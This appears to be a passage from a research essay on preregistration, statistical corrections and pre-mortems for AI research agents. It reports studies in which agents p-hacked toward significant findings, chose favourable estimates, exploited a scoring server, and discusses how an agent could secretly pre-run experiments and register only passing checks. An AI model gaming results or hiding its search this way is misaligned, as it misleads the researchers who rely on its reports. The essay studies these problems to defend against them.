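The problem was easy to miss because the project did have some registrations. An agent's report could mislead in the same way if the agent registered twenty checks, passed them all, and then based its main claim on an analysis that none of them covered. Reviewers should therefore start from the main claim, rather than the list of checks, and look for a check that tests it.

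### A good plan for a weak theory

Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration addresses the wrong problem because it cannot make up for weak theory. In their view, a prediction from a vague theory is not much better than a guess even if it is registered in advance, so we learn little if it comes true. They also argued that a registered plan adds nothing when the theory is strong, because the theory already determines which comparison to make.

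Daniël Lakens and others reply that preregistration is meant to let other people judge how severe a test was, not to improve theories. People can't judge that without knowing which choices the researchers made after seeing the data. Lakens and others add that the critics have not named a real theory that would determine every exclusion and statistical model in advance.

This is a convincing defence of preregistration, but it includes the caveat that a plan cannot fix a bad idea or a bad measure, such as the faulty honesty score.

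Failure-mode checks partly meet the objection, because they usually need less theory than a good hypothesis does. Someone who knows how a scoring script works doesn't need a theory of honesty to suspect that it might credit unreadable answers. Other failures do require theory. It is hard to tell whether a model that behaves well on a test will also behave well when the stakes are real, because that depends on what the test measures, which a count of answers won't settle however carefully it is preregistered.

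Critics also worry that preregistration discourages exploration. In principle, researchers can run as many unplanned analyses as they like if they label them as such, and there is little evidence on whether they explore less in practice. The worry is relevant to agents because those in the weak-to-strong study did best with a vague direction and no fixed workflow. Registered checks can leave an agent free to search for a method however it likes, because they only restrict what it may claim about the method it finds.

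### Registering experiments on AI, and by AI

Vaccaro has proposed preregistration for behavioural experiments in which AI models are the subjects. These experiments cost very little and involve many arbitrary choices. To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers.

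Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three versions that agreed, each with a different model, and presented them as proof that the finding was robust.

Under Vaccaro's template, researchers record the exact model version, the settings and the full wording of every prompt. If another model will grade the answers, they also have to record its version and instructions. Anyone who wants to show that a result holds across several models or prompts must list them all beforehand and report on every one.

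The plan can change during the study, as long as the researcher sets the rule for changing it in advance. For example, a researcher might plan to give the model 500 more tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and to use harder questions if it is above 90%. Researchers also have to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

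John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, since researchers can easily run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier to try many versions in private, and that sharing the code only lets others repeat the version the researcher chose to publish. A sceptic who tries fifty other versions will learn more than any plan could reveal, but Vaccaro is probably right that busy reviewers seldom do this.

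The template is still a proposal, and Vaccaro has not tested whether researchers who use it publish fewer false results. It also relies on researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Researchers who lie about this risk their reputations, but it is less clear what an AI agent would lose.

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every AI scientist submit its hypotheses to a public, machine-readable repository before it starts any simulation or automated laboratory test. The research software could do this with one automatic request, so registering would take very little effort and no one would skip it by accident. The repository would also preserve the failed hypotheses that journals seldom publish, which developers could use to train later systems. Bisht and colleagues admit that getting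 everyone to use one repository would be difficult.

A repository that held only hypotheses would not catch spurious successes like the honesty result, so its entries would also need failure-mode checks. Agents can't always be relied on to draw the right conclusion. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%.

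### When the agent can run the experiment first

There is almost no evidence on what happens when agents register their own work. GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses in the repeat of the tables project and reported a negative finding, but a single run can't show that registering made it more candid.

A timestamp shows when an agent registered a plan, but not what the agent already knew. A psychologist who needs months to recruit 200 people can't easily run the study twice, but the agents that Chen and colleagues used could train a model in about half an hour. An agent could run the experiment privately, register only the checks that the result passes, and then run it again, and the public record would show nothing wrong.

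Vaccaro proposes asking human researchers for their pilot history, while accepting that a dishonest researcher can lie about it. Agents' own reports aren't needed, because a harness can log every training run and every use of the scoring program, and attach the log to the registration. Nobody can keep a comparable record of what a psychologist tries in private. The log is complete only if the agent can't run anything outside the harness.

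An agent can also learn too much before it registers, without intending to cheat. Chen and colleagues' agents commit to a short paper before each training run, but by the time an agent writes its thirtieth, it has seen how dozens of similar methods scored on the same benchmarks. Some supporters of preregistration accept a plan only if the researchers can show that they had no access to the data. By that standard, the thirtieth paper would count as a preregistration only if it covered a test on data not used in the earlier runs.

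Agents can also write detailed plans in minutes, which should reduce vagueness. But the same speed makes it easy to register many plans. If an agent registers a hundred methods that do nothing and tests each at the 5% level, about five will appear to work by chance, each with a detailed plan registered in advance. An agent could also register opposite predictions and later cite only the one that came true.

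The remedy is to judge each plan as part of the set it came from. A claim should be reported with the number of plans the project registered and what happened to each, including any the agent abandoned. Under Bisht and colleagues' proposal, the repository would therefore have to collect results as well as hypotheses.

A hundred plans may also contain far fewer than a hundred distinct ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to suggest new hypotheses based on published papers. For materials science papers, they estimated that ten suggestions from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct hypotheses. Taking the ten suggestions from ten different models raised this only to 3.6. They did not ask for failure checks, but if those overlap as much, a long list of checks written by several models could still miss most of the ways an experiment might go wrong.

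Somebody also has to compare all these plans with the reports, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. At that rate, checking the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues would take about 1,600 to 11,200 hours. Nobody is likely to do that by hand, so an agent's plan has to be precise enough for a program to compare it with the report. Many of the plans that Claesen and colleagues examined were too vague even for a human to check.

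## How search inflates results and how to correct for it

If an agent independently tests 20 methods that do nothing, each at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^20). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Testing each of the 20 methods at the 0.25% level instead lowers the overall chance of a false positive to just under 5%.

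Agents that train models usually compare scores rather than p-values, but luck inflates scores in the same way. Suppose a method's scores are normally distributed across seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An agent that trains with ten seeds and reports only the best score will, on average, overstate the method's mean score by about 3 points.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level | Average lead of the best score over the mean | Lead in points if the standard deviation is 2 |
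|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 standard deviations | 3.1 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 standard deviations | 3.7 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 standard deviations | 5.0 |

Luck on this scale could easily determine which of several good methods ranks first on a leaderboard, though it could not explain a 20-point rise in an honesty score.

If the methods really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if the true averages of 100 methods also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score will be about 7 points above the average, and about half of that lead will be luck. The agent can estimate how much is luck by training the winner again with new seeds. Five new runs would measure its true average to within about a point, and would take two and a half hours on one GPU in a set-up like that of Chen and colleagues. New seeds don't remove luck that comes from the test questions,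 so the rerun needs new questions too.

The attempts in a real search are rarely independent, because an agent tends to vary one analysis instead of inventing new ones. *p-hacking-skills*, a software tool for studying such searches, includes a simulated dataset with no effect and 25,920 defensible ways to analyse it. About 5% of the analyses are significant, as expected by chance, and a searcher needs to find only one of them. The tool's developers simulated a searcher who starts from the planned analysis, changes one choice at a time and stops on reaching significance. The searcher reached significance on 64% of datasets with no effect, after trying about 25 analyses.

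### Asking an agent for a compelling finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) found in *Inference After Coding Agents* that AI agents search in much the same way. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and let the agents choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression.

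Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. A test chosen in advance would have done so about 5% of the time. Luna still reported a significant result on 97% of datasets from three published economics studies in which the researchers had made sure that the treatment had no effect.

Luna's code was not the problem. In a related test, the researchers ran its finished programs on thousands of new datasets that contained no effect, and the false positive rate was between 4.1% and 5.9%. A reviewer who saw only the final program would therefore have found nothing wrong with it. The high rates aren't evidence of dishonesty, since the prompt encouraged the agents to explore the data and asked them to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

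### Replaying the agent

To correct a p-value for this kind of search, we need to know whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis if it had looked less impressive. Nobody can rerun a human researcher with no memory of the data, but an agent can be restarted as often as the budget allows. Gunsilius and colleagues use this in a four-step method:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value and states which model it used and which hypothesis it tested.
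2. The researchers draw random subsamples, often a tenth of the data, and run the agent's finished code on each. They separate the favourable subsamples, where the p-value is at least as low as the original one, from the rest.
3. They restart the agent with the original prompt on subsamples from both groups and count how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. They divide its rate of choosing that analysis on favourable subsamples by its overall rate. The result is the selection multiplier, and the corrected p-value is the original one times the multiplier.

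If the original p-value is p, and the agent chooses the analysis again at rate a₁ on favourable subsamples and a₀ on the others, then:

multiplier = a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

One of their examples uses data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage and employment in fast-food restaurants. The researchers asked Luna for the most statistically compelling result it could justify, and it reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.0252. On replay, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. Its overall rate was therefore 7.33%, giving a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the researchers could only say that the corrected value was below 0.052, so the result no longer passed their test.

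The multiplier was much larger in the simulated trials, with a median of 19. The correction reduced Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1% in those trials and from 97% to 5.9% on the three economics studies.

The method needs data made up of independent units, such as people or restaurants, and a prompt that nobody has revised after seeing results. It also assumes that the agent favours an analysis about as strongly on small subsamples as on the full data. The agent must choose the analysis often enough for its rate to be measurable. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no replay chose the original analysis again, so the researchers could not estimate a corrected value.

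The most important assumption for research agents is what Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent", which means that the agent implemented its analysis correctly and described it accurately. Fei and colleagues often found reports that did not match the code, so somebody has to check the assumption separately before a corrected p-value means much.

Replays also take a lot of run time. The 5.1% figure took 640 replays for each result, and the restaurant example took about 3,000. Even 240 replays would take 11,520 hours if each were a 48-hour alignment run. The method is better suited to an agent that analyses a fixed dataset and can't collect more. An agent that trains models can usually produce new data, and rerunning the winner with new seeds takes far less time.

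### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Agents often notice that they have run many tests and correct for it themselves. On the restaurant data, Sol counted the 26 analyses it had run and applied Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni's, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay method gave a corrected p-value of 0.053.

Sol corrected for 26 analyses, but a valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported, including those it would have tried if the data had looked different. On replay, at least a quarter of Sol's runs chose an analysis outside the original 26, and the number of tests it counted ranged from 6 to 194. Its correction therefore had no guarantee of being valid, but it still eliminated a result that had some support.

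The agents also seldom put the corrected p-value in the headline. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests, while Luna corrected 58%. But no agent gave the corrected p-value as its answer, and it appeared in the opening of at most a quarter of the reports on significant findings. A harness could require the corrected figure in the headline, which would make the reports more transparent but would not fix the count of tests used in the correction.

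### How the request changes the result

Two other studies from 2026 seem at first to show agents resisting this kind of search. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, 2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent answered it 20 times under each of three prompts. Samuel Asher and colleagues (*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, 2026) ran 640 sessions using four published papers that had found no effect. *p-hacking-skills* summarizes those sessions.

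| Request | Data | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Provide one compelling, defensible finding (Gunsilius and colleagues) | Simulated trials with no effect and a free choice of outcome | Reported a significant effect 54% to 98% of the time |
| Analyse the question as someone who believes the hypothesis (Alizadeh and colleagues) | One real survey dataset and a fixed hypothesis | Estimates and verdicts barely changed |
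| Select the results that best fit the hypothesis (Alizadeh and colleagues) | The same | Estimates barely changed; verdicts of support rose from 2 to 18 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 5 for Codex |
| Produce significant results (Asher and colleagues) | Four published null results | Both agents refused and called it misconduct |
| Give an upper bound by reporting the most significant alternative (Asher and colleagues) | The same | Both agents searched and ranked the results by significance |

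The agents in the immigration study could still have picked results, even though the estimates were stable. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every estimate that a run produced, whereas Gunsilius and colleagues counted only the one that the agent chose to report. Under the neutral prompt, an average Claude Code run contained 53 estimates, and about 19% of a run's estimates were significant in the direction of the hypothesis. The agent therefore typically had around ten supporting results to choose from. An agent can p-hack by choosing which estimate to report, and this leaves the full set of estimates unchanged.

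Claude Code's verdicts changed much more than its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to missing decision rules, because 12 of the 20 plans written under the biased instruction did not say what would count as support, compared with 9 under the neutral prompt. But a written rule cannot have protected the agent much. Eighteen of the biased runs declared support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule declared support too. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. In one biased run, the agent adopted a counting rule after seeing that 16 of 18 estimates were in the desired direction. An agent that knows which answer its principal wants should probably not write the decision rule.

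*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) describes a small demonstration that shows the same gap between estimates and conclusions. Fa and Culjak told one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression in a US health survey and another to find none, and both succeeded. The first reported that depression scores fell by 0.0045 points for each extra unit of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported no association, but its margin of error ran from −0.0050 to +0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The estimates are therefore compatible even though the conclusions conflict. The second agent had settled on a less precise analysis and treated a lack of evidence as a negative finding.

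The wording of a request can matter more than its purpose. In Asher and colleagues' sessions, both requests asked for the most significant result, but only one sounded like cheating. Refusing isn't always the best response. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills* recommends that an agent calculate the upper bound, label it as the largest result of a search and describe the search.

A newer model may not behave like the ones in these studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to find results that suited an assigned political persona, but the effect disappeared when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated that experiment with Sonnet 5.5 and Luna. Sonnet 5.5 also declined to lead with the most compelling result on the restaurant data, where its multiplier was almost exactly 1. However, it reported an effect in 74% of the simulated trials that had none.

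### Reusing held-out data

Held-out data loses its value if an agent can keep checking its score. If an agent only guesses on a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of 100 sets of guesses will score about 54%. The agent can raise its score to about 60% by reversing every set that scored below 50% and then answering each question by a majority vote of all 100 sets. It would still get only 50% on new questions. Some agents in the weak-to-strong study used a scoring server in a similar way.

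In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a remedy called the reusable holdout, which limits how much each check reveals. The agent has its own development set. When it asks for a score, a program compares the method's scores on the development set and the held-out set. If the two are close, the program returns the development score, which the agent could have worked out for itself. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the agent gets no more scores. The program also adds noise to the comparison, so the agent can't learn much from whether the two scores were close.

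With a threshold of 3 points, if a method scores 75% on the development set and 74% on the held-out set, the agent receives the development score of 75%. If a method scores 82% on the development set and 75% on the held-out set, the agent receives a figure near the held-out score and learns that most of the apparent gain came from overfitting. The agent can therefore test a very large number of methods as long as few of them overfit.

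The noise also hides small improvements, and the method needs a fairly large held-out set. Like any held-out test, it doesn't protect against a faulty scoring script that grades both sets.

### Adding up evidence with e-values

Agents also test the same hypothesis repeatedly when they collect more data after a disappointing result. In simulations from *p-hacking-skills*, stopping as soon as a result became significant raised the false positive rate from 5% to 19%. E-values allow this kind of stopping without the extra false positives.

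An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It works like the payout on a fair one-dollar bet that an effect exists. If there is no effect, the chance of the bet paying $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, so an e-value of 20 is at least as strong as significance at the 5% level. A researcher can multiply the e-values from successive tests and stop at any point, and if there is no effect, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%.

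One standard way to turn a p-value into an e-value is e = 1 / (2√p). Suppose an agent tests its method on one new batch of questions after another:

| Batch | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 2 | 25 |

The agent can stop after the fourth batch and claim an effect. Being free to stop at any time requires stronger evidence, and with this formula a single batch would have needed a p-value of 0.000625. A batch with a p-value of 1 would have halved the product, which is why the agent must include every batch it runs. It also can't try ten analyses on a batch and convert only the best p-value, because the converted value would no longer average 1 when there is no effect.

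POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses e-values to test scientific hypotheses. An agent designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis, converts their p-values into e-values and combines them. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs, in a fraction of the time. They also point out that it only analyses existing databases and cannot run a new experiment to separate competing explanations. E-values protect against chance results, but not against a test that has little to do with the hypothesis. In one mistake, POPPER took a statistical association involving a gene in one type of white blood cell as evidence of regulation that did not exist.

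### When a registered plan is enough

None of these corrections is needed if the plan fixes one analysis and one rule for the verdict, and the agent applies them once to data not used to write the plan. This approach also has the most statistical power. In simulated trials with a moderate real effect, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, compared with 50% for Luna's findings after the replay correction. With a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%.

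The agent can still explore first, then register the winner and test it with new seeds and new questions. The exploration needs no correction, because the agent bases its claim only on the final test. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes a version of this for studies that use language models to produce or label data. Researchers would register their study for the next model, so they could not tune their prompts on it beforehand.

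If the agent has already seen many scores on the same benchmark, the benchmark needs something like the reusable holdout in addition to a preregistered plan. A plan that allows several looks at the data needs e-values or a stricter threshold. If nobody can collect new data, the replay correction may be the only option.

An agent that may claim success when any one of 20 tests is positive will claim it too often. Requiring a result to pass many failure-mode checks creates the opposite problem, because sound results can fail by chance. If there are 20 independent checks and each wrongly fails a sound result 5% of the time, 64% of sound results will fail at least one.

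The plan can prevent this by stating in advance that a failed check counts only if it fails again with new seeds and new questions. The chance that a given check fails a sound result twice is 0.25%, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to about 5%. The retest also lets more bad results through, because a check that catches a real fault 90% of the time will catch it twice in a row only 81% of the time.

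## Using a pre-mortem to predict how an experiment will mislead

A team can preregister a check only for a failure it has thought of. In a pre-mortem, the team looks for possible failures by assuming that its plan has already failed and writing down why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) sets out the usual procedure. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone independently lists reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too tactful to raise. They then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons are recorded. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

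In a pre-mortem, people assume that the project has failed and explain why, instead of saying what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary critique. Klein thinks this makes it safer to disagree. In one session, a man who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that software for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. An AI agent working alone has no colleagues to offend, so it may gain less from the exercise.

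Klein's wording also has to change for an experiment. If someone asks an agent why its project failed, it will probably explain why it got no result, for instance because training was unstable or took too long. Trehan and Chopra's agent mostly listed such pitfalls for its world-model projects. To predict a spurious success, the agent has to imagine a result that looks good but is wrong. For the honesty experiment, the instruction might be: "The honesty score rose by 20 points. A month later, another team showed that the model was no more honest than before. Explain what the first team got wrong." This doesn't mention unreadable answers, but it gives the agent a reason to look at the scoring script.

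### What the 30% figure measures

In a 1989 study of prospective hindsight by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that a future event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Jason Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that the study counted the reasons and did not assess their quality. Advocates of the pre-mortem nevertheless often use the number to say that the method makes people 30% better at spotting risks, and Klein writes that prospective hindsight increases people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

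If an agent would normally list ten ways for an experiment to mislead, a 30% increase would bring the list to thirteen. We can't tell from the study whether the extra three would be real dangers, trivial ones or repeats of the first ten.

### Tests on people

Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins gave 178 students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and had them evaluate it in one of five ways. According to Collins, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. Once the students had thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop among 53 students assessing a plan to deal with a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, they found no significant difference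 between doing the exercise alone and doing it in a group, although a sample that small could easily miss one.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident in the plan, and it may not change what they do. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, but they tended to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. They also did no more than the other groups to improve their results. An agent with the same tendency would blame the benchmark and overlook its own code, so a harness could require some entries about the agent's code, data and choice of measure.

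A 2016 experiment by Gallop and colleagues came closest to testing whether people name the failures that occur. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others ran a pre-mortem. The scenario came from a real project, and an expert panel compared each team's list with the serious risks the project had missed. Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found more of these missed risks, as well as more risks that the panel rated both creative and plausible. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the technique, says the pre-mortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

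That is encouraging, but it is one engineering case, and the panel had to judge what counted as a match. None of the other studies shows that the failures people named were the ones that occurred. The largest collection of real pre-mortems, EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, does not show this either, because it does not report how many of the risks materialised. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from the Savannah River nuclear site. The pre-mortems took about three hours each and produced an average of 32 risks, for a total of 1,232. Of the 425 risks that projects entered in their formal registers, 74% came from pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews.

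The way someone asks for objections may matter more than the meeting itself. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, both when they weighed evidence on social issues and when they checked their impressions of someone's personality. If models respond similarly, asking an agent what its data would look like if the method had not worked should be more useful than telling it to be rigorous. The study measured bias, though, so it can't show that people predict failures correctly.

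### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers often use a more systematic method called failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. A team maps a process step by step and lists how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe its effects would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

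The detection score is particularly useful for research. A crashed training run may be common and expensive, but it is easy to notice. A scoring script that counts gibberish as honest should get a high detection score because the run looks successful.

Multiplying the scores is harder to defend. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scores are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Consider two failures that are equally hard to detect:

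| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk number | Risk number if severity rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild but frequent | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| Severe but less frequent | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

The same one-point increase in severity adds 64 to one risk number and 24 to the other, which can lead to odd priorities in practice. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, the top-ranked failure was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which had a severity of 5 and a risk number of 400. Overriding a failed dose check ranked lower, with a risk number of 360, even though its severity was 9.

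Team members also disagree about the scores. In the radiotherapy study, individual scores for 17 of the 34 failures varied by more than 5 points on at least one scale before the team met to agree on final values. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, which compares scores from physicists at several institutions, attributes much of the initial spread to physicists interpreting the failures differently. The spread shrank when the group rewrote the failures as concrete scenarios. Agents should list failures just as concretely, because two people can more easily agree on the severity of "the script counts unreadable answers as honest" than of "the metric may be unreliable," which could mean many things.

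A team can agree on a list of possible failures that leaves out the most common one. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams list how the use of two antibiotics could go wrong, then compared their lists with 22 incidents staff had reported over the previous three years. The teams had named the type of failure behind 13 of the incidents. Neither team had listed omitted doses, which were the most frequently reported problem and accounted for seven of the other nine.

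The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Underreporting could explain part of that difference, but it doesn't explain why the teams left the omitted doses off their list. Those were in the hospital's database before the teams met, so anyone who checked it could have added them.

### Language models naming problems in advance

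There is very little direct evidence on whether language models can foresee how an experiment will mislead. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a ready-made pre-mortem for AI agents, includes a warning that all the evidence for the technique comes from people.

The most relevant test is *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), in which Reber, Reber and colleagues had models forecast the results of 59 college basketball games and the answers to 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. The models first predicted their own cruxes, the factual questions on which their forecasts would disagree and whose answers could change the conclusion. They then forecast each event many times, and the researchers compared the forecasts in pairs to find the real cruxes.

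The models' predictions were poor. Reber and colleagues pooled the predicted and real cruxes, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and counted how many groups contained both kinds. The two kinds overlapped less than when the labels were shuffled at random, so the models' predictions differed systematically from what their forecasts went on to disagree about. This doesn't mean the models did worse than guessing, because even two lists drawn from the same source would, on average, overlap only about as much as the shuffled ones.

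Part of the difference was the level of detail. Before one game, one model's predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts disagreed about details such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a particular earlier game. On the Metaculus questions, the models had to predict the cruxes without the search results that the forecasts used, which may explain some of their mistakes. For the basketball games, however, they had read the same scouting reports as the forecasters.

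These results may not carry over to research agents. The basketball forecasts came from a small OpenAI model and three open-weight models, and stronger models might do better. A disagreement between forecasts also differs from an error in an experiment. Still, the results are a good reason not to trust a list just because the model that will do the work wrote it.

A harness could instead adapt the method that Reber and colleagues used to find the real cruxes. It would start several fresh sessions, ask each to write an analysis plan for the same experiment, and look for differences between the plans. If one plan counts unreadable answers as honest and another leaves them out, the treatment of unreadable answers belongs on the list, even if no session predicted that it would cause trouble. More sessions would probably reveal more differences. In the basketball study, the median number of distinct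 cruxes rose from 4 with two forecasts of a game to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. However, this method would miss any assumption that every session shares.

Models do better at correcting plans. *SIMMER* (2026) tested six models on practical tasks such as cooking. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 criticised and revised their own plans, failures fell by more than 40%, but this barely helped weaker models and sometimes made their plans worse. Predicting the consequences of one step at a time helped all six. For two mid-tier models, it removed 45% to 66% of immediate failures but only 26% of latent ones, which don't show up straight away. Spurious success is closer to a latent failure, so the 26% figure is probably the better guide. An agent could do the same for an experiment by asking what each step, from loading the data to computing the score, would produce if something had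 gone wrong.

It also matters that the agent writes its list before it gathers evidence. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that, before making a change, predicts what the change will achieve and lists concrete ways the prediction could be wrong. It may gather evidence only after it has done both, which the paper compares to preregistration. According to the paper, the stages are separate because a model that raises and checks concerns in one loop tends to raise only those it expects to resolve easily. An agent writing failure checks for its own experiment has the same incentive, since a check it expects to pass is unlikely to count against its results.

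### Who should write the list

The agent that designed the experiment is the obvious author of the list, but there are at least three alternatives.

| Source of the list | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that designed the experiment | Knows the code, data and plan in detail | May build the same mistaken assumption into the plan and the list |
| A fresh session or another model | Has no plan of its own to defend | Similar training may leave it with similar blind spots |
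| A human specialist | Can question whether the experiment measures the right thing | Has limited time and may not foresee mistakes that only AI agents make |
| A library of past errors | Includes failures that nobody present would have thought of | Contains nothing about new kinds of failure |

The best place to start a pre-mortem is a library of past failures. The hospital teams would have found the omitted doses in such a library. One for research agents could be built from the historical software bugs and the patterns that Fei and colleagues counted. EFCOG offers some support from engineering. It suggests that the later reviews found risks the pre-mortems had missed partly because reviewers worked from guide lists, though they also knew more about the projects by then.

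Some agent systems already use past errors. *PreFlect* (2026) has a model compare an agent's plan with a classified list of errors before the agent acts, using examples of earlier failures and successes. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) turns failed runs into forecasts that a separate agent can use. Each forecast must describe a problem the agent could have anticipated at that step and cannot include measurements or answers that only became known later.

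A library of research errors should list checks that are general enough to reuse. For example, "count unreadable answers before and after training" would apply to many experiments, while "check that the score isn't 75%" would be useless for the next honesty experiment.

Someone has to imagine the failures that a library doesn't list, and it is debatable whether an agent can look beyond its own assumptions to do so. One reason for optimism is that agents often know more than they use. The agent in the energy forecast knew how well a working network should perform, but applied that knowledge only after its comparison had gone wrong. A pre-mortem might have prompted it to do so earlier. A model's training data also covers mistakes in far more fields than any one researcher has read about. And the agent doesn't need to foresee every bug, since broad checks can catch some that nobody predicted.

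On the other hand, predicting what will be wrong with a result is harder than criticising it once it is finished, and the battery agent failed even at criticising. An agent will probably list failures that are compatible with its own theory, as Trehan and Chopra's agent did in the jailbreak project. Changing the model may not help much, since Bisht and colleagues gained little variety by using ten models instead of one.

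The pessimists have better evidence about assumptions over what an experiment means, while the optimists have better evidence about routine mistakes in code and data. Humans should therefore spend their limited time on those assumptions, though they have blind spots too, as Wen and colleagues did about their agents' hacks. A research team could follow EFCOG's recommendation to invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

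A fairly easy experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give the four kinds of author only the original plans from finished runs with known faults, such as those in AutoResearchEval. They could then count how many of the real faults each author predicts and how many of the predicted problems never occurred, neither of which the 30% figure measures.

### The cost of a long list

Testing the failures an agent predicts takes much longer than listing them. If an agent registered 32 failures, the average for a Savannah River pre-mortem, and each check needed a half-hour training run like those of Chen and colleagues, checking one method would take 16 hours.

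People also have limited time for the exercise. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study of hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics over six months but completed only eight analyses. They dropped seven because participants lacked time.

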